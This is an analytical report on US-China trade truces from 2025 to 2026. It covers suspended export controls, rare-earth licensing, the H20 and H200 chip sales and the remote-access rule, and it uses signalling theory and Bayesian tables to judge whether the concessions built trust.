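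The first set of amendments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removes the Affiliates Rule on 10 November 2025, and the second restores the same text a year later. The concession would therefore end unless officials acted to extend it. Export control rules are also exempt from the usual requirement to give notice and invite comment, so BIS could have restored the rule early as quickly as it had suspended it.

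Bessent announced an extension of the trade truce on 23 September 2026, as Xi arrived in Washington for a summit, according to ChinaTechNews's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). BIS and MOFCOM carried it out on 9 November, one day before their suspensions were due to end. The law firm Dechert's note to exporters, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), stresses that BIS did not change the rule itself. MOFCOM gave no details beyond the new date, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November, MOFCOM also extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027.

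| Agreement | Tariff suspension or wider truce runs | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 14 May to 12 August 2025 | 90 days |
| Stockholm renewal | 12 August to 10 November 2025 | 90 days |
| Busan | 10 November 2025 to 10 November 2026 | 1 year |
| Extension of Busan | 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027 | 2 months |

### Osgood's alternative

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a different way for rivals to lower tension in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. One side declares that it wants to reduce tension, then makes a series of small concessions on its own. It announces each concession beforehand, carries it out on schedule, and invites the rival to reciprocate without requiring it to. If the rival does nothing, the first side continues for a while. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession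 is larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side retaliates just enough to restore the earlier position. Throughout, it keeps enough weapons to survive if it has misjudged the rival.

The usual example of a reassurance move is President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, in which he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech, and within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. Washington and Moscow had other reasons to want the treaty, including their fear after the Cuban missile crisis, so the speech was not the only cause.

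One small concession proves little, since a hostile government could make one too, and Quek's experiment with threats suggests that it may earn no trust. But a hostile government has less and less reason to make a fourth or fifth concession when the first three have brought nothing in return. GRIT therefore provides evidence of the sender's intentions mainly when the sender continues without reciprocation.

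The truces worked in almost the opposite way to GRIT. Each concession depended on getting something in return. In early November 2026 China's commerce ministry said it was open to buying more American farm goods, but only if both sides carried out their planned tariff cuts, while Bessent told Beijing that progress depended on "concrete results" (AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026)). Exporters also got very little notice, with 47 days between Bessent's announcement of the extension and the BIS rule that put it into effect. The truce concessions also lapsed unless renewed, whereas a GRIT concession stays in place until the sender withdraws it.

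China's decision on 24 November 2026 to renew its suspension of the minerals ban comes closest to what Osgood had in mind. Eight days earlier, Washington had tightened its chip controls, and MOFCOM had called the new rules a departure from the two leaders' consensus, as Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The suspension had three days left, and Beijing could have retaliated without announcing anything by letting it expire, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. However, Beijing did not present the renewal as a gesture, and Zhao Minghao of Fudan University described it as a way to stop the AI dispute from spilling over into trade.

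### What a swap reveals

Suppose that a benign government loses 1 by suspending an export control, while a hostile government loses 3 because it had plans for the control. Suppose also that either government gains 2 from being trusted. If the suspension is a gift, only the benign government will make it, so the rival learns which kind it is dealing with. If the rival instead offers relief worth 4 in exchange, the benign government gains 3 and the hostile one gains 1, even if neither becomes more trusted. Both will sign, so the rival learns nothing about which kind it is dealing with.

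Both sides stood to gain a lot from the Busan deal, because American factories needed magnets and Chinese exporters needed lower tariffs. Washington would have wanted the magnets even if it meant to hold China's economy down, and Beijing would have wanted the tariff cuts even if it meant to exploit American restraint.

A temporary deal may suit a hostile government particularly well because it buys time. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) noted that companies could use the year to stockpile and look for other suppliers. New supply takes much longer than a year. Kern's *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen* (2026) reports that Lynas, an Australian producer, does not expect to make yttrium, a rare earth that protects turbine blades, until 2028. An American government planning a confrontation would want calm until then, and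 a Chinese government with similar plans would want calm while its chip industry caught up.

Much of what the two sides exchanged was also new. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. The October rules on rare earths were a month old, and their widest provisions had not yet started. Suspending both put the two countries back where they had been in mid-September. If that earned trust, a government could earn more at any time by making a new threat and withdrawing it.

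Several parts of the bargain did go beyond the September position. The United States cut its tariffs, and China promised to buy soybeans and suspended the retaliatory tariffs it had announced since March. China also suspended its minerals ban, which was nearly a year old, though Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out that exporters still need licences and still may not supply American military users (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). Each side got something in return for these steps too, so they are also weak evidence.

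China acted first, which can make a swap slightly reassuring. It suspended its October rules on 7 November 2025, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on 10 November. Beijing was exposed for three days, and could have reinstated its rules if BIS had not followed through.

How much Washington gave up by suspending the Affiliates Rule is unclear. BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year. That is few for a rule that may cover tens of thousands of firms, probably because many exporters would sooner drop a customer than apply. Bloomberg Law's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) took the formal suspension as a sign that the administration meant to keep its commitments. It was only a weak sign, because even a hostile administration would have kept this commitment, at least until the magnets arrived.

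Accepting the Busan terms was about as weak a signal as the American half of the Lima statement, with a likelihood ratio just above 1.

### Whether renewals build a record

Defenders of the truces can reply that one swap is weak evidence of sincere cooperation but a series of swaps is stronger evidence. A government that only pretended to cooperate would be expected to walk away at a deadline or cheat on a delivery eventually. This is a good argument if the deliveries were honest and the chances to cheat were worth taking.

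The two sides' record of keeping their commitments is mixed. Bessent said in September 2026 that China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on a separate pledge to buy other farm goods. The White House puts that pledge at $17 billion a year. After the Washington summit, the two sides proposed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of each other's goods but had not settled the details when Trump reached Shenzhen in November. The United States has kept the Affiliates Rule suspended throughout.

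American officials complain most about mineral licences. Reuters' *China rare earth firms halt some US shipments over geopolitical worries* (2026) quotes people in the trade who say some American companies had waited more than six months for a licence. Exports of many rare earths and magnets had recovered since the spring of 2025, but yttrium shipments to the United States were still about half their 2024 level. China shipped no yttrium there for two months, then 27 tons in July. Argus, a price-reporting agency, put yttrium at about $1.15 million a ton in Europe in November and $9,144 in China. Kern says the two prices barely differed before the controls.

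It is hard to tell how much of this is deliberate. Japan, which has its own quarrels with Beijing, received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide in September 2026, down from 51,000 a year earlier, so American buyers were not singled out. Some Chinese suppliers turned customers away without being ordered to, because they feared punishment after Beijing imposed sanctions in August on an American organisation that audits supply chains. The delays also came from the April licensing rules, which were never part of the October pause. Kern calls the extension of that pause a "cheap gift" because the metal that buyers most needed was under the April rules.

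The dispute goes back to the two accounts of Busan. An official relying on the White House's list would conclude that China had broken a promise to lift controls on rare earths, while one relying on MOFCOM's notices would conclude that the ministry was doing what it had announced. Under the method for comparing readouts given earlier, Washington should have counted only on what both texts contained in November 2025.

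Both governments also added new measures during the truce. From December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, restricted Chinese testing laboratories, drones, routers, undersea cables and other equipment. Reuters reports that when American officials raised rare earths, Chinese officials replied that these restrictions violated the truce. In June 2026 China put 10 American firms on its export control list and barred 46 from government procurement, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (Seth, 2026). The terms the White House published forbid neither country's measures, since China had agreed to lift existing listings and Washington had agreed to nothing about telecoms equipment.

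An American official might assess the Chinese half of this record as follows. The probabilities are again guesses. The last column gives the official's updated belief, after each act, that China is benign, starting from 0.30.

| Chinese act | Probability if benign | Probability if hostile | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the Busan terms | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.31 |
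| Buys the promised soybeans | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 | 0.34 |
| Leaves many mineral licences waiting | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Renews the minerals suspension after the new chip controls | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

After a year of conduct, this official's belief is almost the same as it was after the first signature. The result depends mostly on the third row. If the official blames an overworked licensing office and raises that row's first figure to 0.6, the final belief is 0.37. If the official thinks Beijing is rationing on purpose and lowers the figure to 0.3, the final belief is 0.23.

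A Chinese official could do the same calculation for the United States. Washington agreed to the Busan terms and then to their extension, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. It also tightened its chip controls in November 2026. If that tightening has the ratio of 0.67 guessed earlier for the 2023 controls, the official's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.24, before counting the telecoms restrictions.

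The length of the renewals doesn't support the case for growing trust either. The jump from 90 days to a year at Busan was encouraging, but the next term, two months, was the shortest of all. An innocent explanation is that the two sides were hoping for something larger. Bessent said he had met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier who leads the trade talks, to see whether they could do "a bigger deal". MOFCOM said the two months would let both sides assess how the arrangement was working, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). But a short term also gives each government an earlier chance to threaten the other again.

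### Trust or mutual hostages

The suspended rules may work much like the hostages, often sons, that rulers once exchanged to seal treaties. The exchange let a king rely on a neighbour whose intentions he did not trust. Washington can cut thousands of Chinese subsidiaries off from American goods, Beijing can cut factories off from magnets, and each knows the other could do it within days.

The best evidence for some trust is that both governments held back when they had an excuse not to. China kept the minerals ban suspended after the November chip rules. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Beijing was showing patience because different American agencies behave differently, which suggests that Beijing still believed Trump. Trump delayed tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit and told reporters that one would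 not want to insult China just before arriving, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Washington announced plans in late November for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, but people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the total rate would stay within the level the two sides had agreed.

These acts also fit the hostage explanation, and other evidence fits it better. Neither government has repealed any of the suspended rules. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told Reuters that China had used its rare-earth controls very effectively to restrain BIS. She expected Beijing to loosen them a little around the September summit in response to American complaints. Zhao said that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip measure goes further. China also kept adding controls. Exporters of certain walking and wheeled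 robots will need licences from 29 December 2026, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investors' website.

Companies did not act as if they expected the truce to last. Buyers rushed to stockpile erbium, a rare earth covered by the suspended October rules, because they feared Beijing would let the suspension lapse (Antena 3's *China pregătește noi restricții la exporturi* (2026)). The Chinese price of ytterbium, another of these metals, rose by about three-quarters between June and late summer. Investment in projects that depended on open trade would have been a sign that companies believed the two governments. Traders can be wrong about governments, but having money at stake gave them a reason to judge carefully.

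The two explanations differ most on what happens when one side no longer needs the other. A truce based on mutual dependence should weaken once American companies can buy yttrium elsewhere or Chinese companies can make their own advanced chips, whereas one based on trust should survive. Neither change has happened yet, so the explanations can't yet be tested this way. For now, mutual dependence explains nearly everything in the record, and trust is needed at most to explain why Beijing renewed the minerals suspension early.

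The truce still has some value. Hostages kept many treaties alive for years, and a quiet year gives the two governments time to talk about other things. But the truce may end for reasons unrelated to either side's intentions. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January 2027, with China falling back on its rare-earth controls.

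| | Geneva and London, both sides | Busan, United States | Busan, China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: each side was paid at once | Weak: tariff relief and a suspended rule, in exchange for minerals and farm sales | Weak: suspended rules, most of them a month old, in exchange for lower tariffs |
| Reception | Weak: each accused the other of cheating within weeks | Weak: China suspended controls, but as its side of the swap | Weak: the US suspended a control, but as its side of the swap |
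| Durability | Weak: both sides had imposed wide new controls by October 2025 | Middling: the Affiliates Rule has stayed suspended for more than a year | Middling: the October rules and the minerals ban have stayed suspended for more than a year, but licences have been slow |
| Rival explanations | Weak: tariffs that neither economy could bear for long | Weak: American factories' need for magnets | Weak: tariff relief, and a calm period before the 2027 party congress |

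China could arguably get a strong grade for durability, since its suspensions outlasted the November chip rules. But they had done so by only a few weeks, and MOFCOM was still threatening countermeasures.

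## Selling AI chips to China, from the H20 to the H200

Washington handled AI chips mostly outside the truces, and allowing their sale to China looks like its largest concession of the period. In July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a chip weak enough to fit under earlier limits. In December it approved sales of the H200, which is nearly seven times as powerful. The size of the concession depends on what Washington expected to gain from the sales.

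### How BIS measures a chip

BIS scores a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations the chip can carry out each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length accounts for chips processing short numbers faster than long ones. The H200 carries out about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

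BIS also divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres to get its performance density. Under the October 2023 rule, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China whatever its density, and chips with a lower TPP needed one if they were dense enough. At a density of about 3, the requirement began at a TPP of 2,400. Nvidia gave the H20 a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368.

The third measure is memory bandwidth, which is how fast the processor can read from memory. A company running a finished AI model often needs this more than processing power, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters for each word it produces. The H20 nearly matches the H200 on this measure. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, complained that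 the H20 far outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in memory.

| | H20 | H200 | Rubin, Nvidia's newest | Limit for H200-type licences since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | About 2,400 | About 16,000 | About 140,000 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 22,000 | 6,500 |

The Rubin column uses the figures Nvidia gave when it announced the chip, and its TPP is for training on 4-bit numbers. The Blackwell generation came between the H200 and Rubin. Nvidia said in November 2025 that the best Blackwell chips trained models five times faster than the H200's generation and cut the cost of running models to a tenth, according to Climateer Investing (2025). Nvidia has an interest in making its new products look good, but even a much smaller gap would leave a Chinese buyer of H200s well behind an American buyer of Blackwells.

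### From the H20 ban to the H200 licence

Nvidia made the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule stopped sales of its first two chips for that market, the A800 and H800. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, which effectively banned sales until the department began issuing licences in July.

In August the administration announced that Nvidia and AMD would hand over 15% of their revenue from such sales. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published any regulation to put this into effect (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia sold no H20s to China that quarter. In the next quarter it sold only about $50 million worth because the large orders it had expected never came, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call.

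Bessent said in November 2025 that Blackwell chips were the "crown jewel" but that China might buy them once Nvidia had moved two to four generations ahead (Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments*). A month later Trump applied the same reasoning to the older H200. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy it and that the US government would take 25%. He said he had informed Xi and that Xi had "responded positively".

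The government collects its 25% as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia imports them into the United States, pays the tariff, and then exports them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the administration did not take a share of the sale price, the arrangement it had proposed for the H20.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms and took effect on 15 January. For chips up to the level of the H200, BIS began reviewing applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. An exporter must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and that its total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of its shipments to American users. An independent American laboratory must test samples before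 export. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list the Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.

The easing applied only to buyers inside China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere, and repeated in mid-2026 that the licence requirement applied to those companies worldwide, according to CM Trade Law (2026). On paper, a Chinese company could get an H200 more easily for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

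### Why Washington eased the controls

Supporters of the sales usually explained them as a way to keep China as a customer. Chinese engineers prefer Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, and companies that have written programs for it have to rewrite them to use Huawei's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said the idea of selling China lagging chips was that "you can take market share away from Huawei" (Eastland, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*, 2025).

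Others described the chips as something to trade. Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in July 2025, when Washington needed Chinese magnets. In January 2026 Sacks endorsed a social media post's claim that a bill to limit chip sales "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). On this view, a president needs to be free to loosen and tighten the controls as talks require. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the H200 licences as a special agreement negotiated by Washington and Beijing.

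There is little evidence that the sales were meant to reassure China. The strongest is that Trump told Xi about the H200 decision before announcing it and publicised Xi's reaction. Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit, "We don't want to decouple. We just need to de-risk" (Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*). A Chinese official who worries that Washington wants to hold China's economy down could take some comfort from that, but Bessent was defending new restrictions when he said it.

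American officials' explanations also weakened any reassurance. If Sacks was right, Washington was selling chips to take customers from China's leading chipmaker, which is close to what Beijing had accused it of since 2022.

### What the sales cost the United States

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese buyers, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If all of them were H200s, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, equal to that of 5.9 million H20s or 100,000 Rubin chips.

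In his July 2025 letter, Moolenaar estimated that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Ascend 910B processors that year, while American companies planned to deploy over 14 million AI processors. The approvals therefore covered more than four times a year's output of a leading Chinese chip, and about 6% of the planned American total. Moolenaar assumed that Huawei's output had not grown, so the comparison with Chinese output probably overstates the gain to China. He argued that Washington should judge a chip against the best one China can make in quantity, and by that standard selling the H200 is a large concession.

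Sacks's side answers that Chinese companies would otherwise buy Huawei chips and so fund the development of its next ones. In December, Moolenaar disputed the evidence for this, writing that Huawei's apparent gains had come from chips it obtained illegally through shell companies and that its next product would be a step backwards (The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*). Both arguments can be partly right, since a Chinese laboratory can train a better model this year on American chips while Huawei loses a customer it needs for next year.

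A sender gives up less by making an offer when it expects the other side to accept little of it. Four days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." By the time BIS published its terms in January, Washington had reason to expect that China would take far fewer H200s than it was allowed to buy. Moolenaar's figures therefore show the most the United States could have given up, and the expected loss was considerably lower.

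The government's 25% share of sales was worth a modest amount. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue (Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*). A quarter of that is $600 million, or about 0.01% of annual federal revenue. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had thought H200 sales to China could reach $10 billion a year, which would have brought the government $2.5 billion. The share still matters for judging intentions, because a government that charges for access is behaving as a seller.

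The political backlash was greater, and most of it came from Trump's own party. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored a bill that would let Congress block chip licences, as it can block arms sales. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. The bill included a two-year ban on selling Blackwell chips to China (Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026)). Mast said the subject was "the future of military warfare" and told Sacks that he advised against selling H200s. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, called the new policy a strategic mistake, noting that the Justice Department had just broken up a network that smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips to China (Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule* (2026)).

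Opposition grew during the year. In March the committee advanced another bill, the Chip Security Act, to stop smuggling (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)). In June Mast drafted an amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), to write controls on AI chips into law. In November his committee released the list of approved buyers. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the chips were for companies the Pentagon associates with the Chinese military (Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*). But only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list of such companies when BIS approved the licences. The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, quickly withdrawn them, and not listed them again until June.

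At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "our national security was jeopardized", and the senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, asked why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

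Trump accepted this criticism even though he could have dropped the policy at any time, which is some evidence that he valued the policy. It is weaker evidence that he valued China's trust, because Huang had lobbied him for months. Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026) cites a BBC finding that Trump's investment portfolios traded Nvidia shares at least 44 times between January and September 2026. The White House says independent managers run the portfolios and Trump cannot direct them.

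How much the H200 decision should have changed a Chinese official's view of the United States depends on which American argument the official believed. Suppose the official began with a 0.30 probability that the United States was benign, and thought a benign government would approve the sales with probability 0.6. If the official accepted Moolenaar's view that the chips were a large gift of computing power, a hostile government might have approved the sales with probability 0.4, and the official's probability that the United States was benign should rise to 0.39. If the official accepted Sacks's view that the sales would weaken Huawei, a hostile government would have been at least as likely as a benign one to approve them. Assuming it was equally likely, the official's probability should stay at 0.30.

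### How Beijing took the offer

Beijing first responded to the H20 licences by questioning Nvidia. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors", hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

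The Chinese authorities then went further. Press reports in August said officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. In September officials reportedly told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In October customs officers reportedly began checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. By then Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen to zero.

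Chinese officials considered the H200 more carefully than the H20 because Chinese companies wanted it more. In December 2025 they held emergency meetings about whether to admit it, and one proposal would have required companies to buy a set ratio of Chinese chips with each purchase (Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025)). The economic planning and industry ministries asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they needed and what for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In the same week, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in support for its own chip industry.

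By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy the H200, but none had received any. In July Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. That month Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in all, but should run the models on Chinese chips (CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). Nvidia told American regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting some H200 sales.

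In early November, Reuters' sources said that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October and less than $1 billion in the quarter before. Spread over 600,000 chips, the total for both quarters is under $6,000 each, while a server with eight of them sells for about $900,000 on the unofficial market in mainland China. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those chips as sales, or the estimate is too high, or many reached Hong Kong by other routes.

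On 17 November Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders from the Chinese", The Straits Times reported. But Chinese companies wanted the chips and lacked approval from Beijing. The licence applications covered 950,000 chips for Alibaba alone, of which BIS approved 75,000. Chinese companies had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

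Beijing's caution cost Chinese companies a lot. By late October the unofficial price of an H200 server had roughly tripled in a year, while their own government was holding H200 chips in Hong Kong. Beijing would have had less reason to accept that cost if it had expected Washington to keep the supply open. It may simply have wanted to build up Huawei, as Sacks said, and would have protected it from a friendly supplier too. But self-reliance is also China's main protection against another American ban, and Washington had banned the H20 only eight months before it offered the H200. On either explanation, Beijing did not relax a protective measure in response to the sales.

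### The rule on renting chips abroad

While few H200s were arriving in China, Chinese companies were renting newer chips abroad. In 2023 BIS had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but had not explicitly included chips whose computing power a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips (The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)).

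Megaspeed, based in Singapore, was one of the companies that rented to Chinese customers. On 12 November 2026 Huang resigned after reports of an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials suspect of links to Chinese spies. Beijing denied spying, and Megaspeed says it follows the rules. On 13 November Bessent publicly blamed the Commerce Department for resisting restrictions on Megaspeed that Treasury, State and Defense had wanted for months (The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). He said Trump had made it very clear that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100. However, Trump himself had approved the H200, which is above the H100.

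The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on remote access on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or a few other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million, in one data centre or across several that share work. That is about 750 H200s, or fewer than 90 Rubin chips.

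The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips for local customers and later rented them to ByteDance, it would need permission for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS left out systems that recommend products or videos to users because it did not think they posed the same threat. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence in any case, unless the customer is American.

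BIS claimed that renting such chips to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power. A Chinese company that had followed the earlier advice would now learn that Washington thought it had been breaking the law.

By 26 November Nvidia had paused orders from data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. One cloud executive described "sheer chaos in the region", because nobody knew how to apply for the new licence during the 90 days (Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). The Commerce Department also put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

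The scandal probably explains why the rule appeared that week, but the rule is 132 pages long, so officials must have written most of it earlier. It was also published three days after filing, which meant it took effect on the day of the summit. Washington could presumably have chosen another date, but there is no sign that it tried to.

### What a receiver learns from both at once

Washington had allowed the sale of hundreds of thousands of second-tier chips and then blocked the rental of better ones. Bessent defended the combination, saying it made little sense to refuse to sell a company a chip but let it lease the same chip abroad. He said Trump had drawn a "very firm line" at the H200. By his account, both moves were part of one policy of selling China older chips while keeping the newest away from it.

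Either a benign United States that feared only military uses or a hostile one that wanted China to stay behind and keep buying might adopt that policy. If a Chinese official initially saw a 0.30 probability that the United States was benign, and thought a benign government would adopt the whole package with probability 0.5 and a hostile one with probability 0.6, seeing it adopted would lower the 0.30 to 0.26. If a single decision produced both the approvals and the rule, they count as one piece of evidence.

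The details of the licences do not fit either motive well. BIS approved all 150,000 chips sought for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed, but only 8% of what Alibaba sought, though Alibaba was not on the list at the time. A government worried mainly about the Chinese military would have been most careful with Tencent. Tencent's allowance was also 200 times the number of chips that a Chinese company now needs a licence to rent abroad.

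A divided government explains these inconsistencies better. When BIS, which had licensed the H200, announced the restrictions in the November rule, it made the unusual statement that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). If the two policies came from rival groups of officials, they are separate pieces of evidence, but they are better evidence of which group is winning than of what the United States wants. An H200 licence would then do little to reassure Beijing, since the other group might end the sales within a year.

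Treating the acts as separate also gives a discouraging result. If the official accepted Moolenaar's view of the H200, the H200's likelihood ratio of 1.5 would cancel out the 0.67 used earlier for tighter chip controls, and the official's belief would stay at 0.30. If the official accepted Sacks's view, it would fall to 0.22. A real official would probably end even lower, because people in Kim's experiment gave conciliatory acts less weight than threatening ones.

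Beijing's handling of the chips in Hong Kong over the coming months will help show its view. The new rule makes rented computing power scarcer, so each H200 is worth more to Chinese companies than it was in October. If Beijing keeps holding back the 600,000 chips, it is making a bigger sacrifice to avoid depending on American supply, which would suggest that the licences did little to reassure it. If it lets them in, either need or trust could equally explain the change.

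| | H20 licences, July 2025 | H200 approvals, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Weak: a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits | Middling: far more computing power than China could make for itself, and a fight with Congress, but with a 25% charge and few sales expected |
| Reception | Weak: Beijing questioned Nvidia and discouraged purchases | Weak: Beijing rationed imports and kept supporting its own chipmakers |
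| Durability | Middling: Washington has allowed sales at this level for more than a year | Too early: the policy was just short of a year old in early December 2026 and still in force |
| Rival explanations | Weak: American factories' need for magnets, and Nvidia's lobbying | Weak: revenue, lobbying, and a wish to take customers from Huawei |

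## The 2026 dialogue, incident channel and Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and officials reported a new step on AI each time. In Beijing in May they agreed to government talks on AI. In Washington in September they agreed on a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations.

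### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years. Four days after it ended, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI at his daily briefing, saying the presidents had held constructive exchanges on the subject and agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had given the two countries a more pragmatic way to discuss AI.

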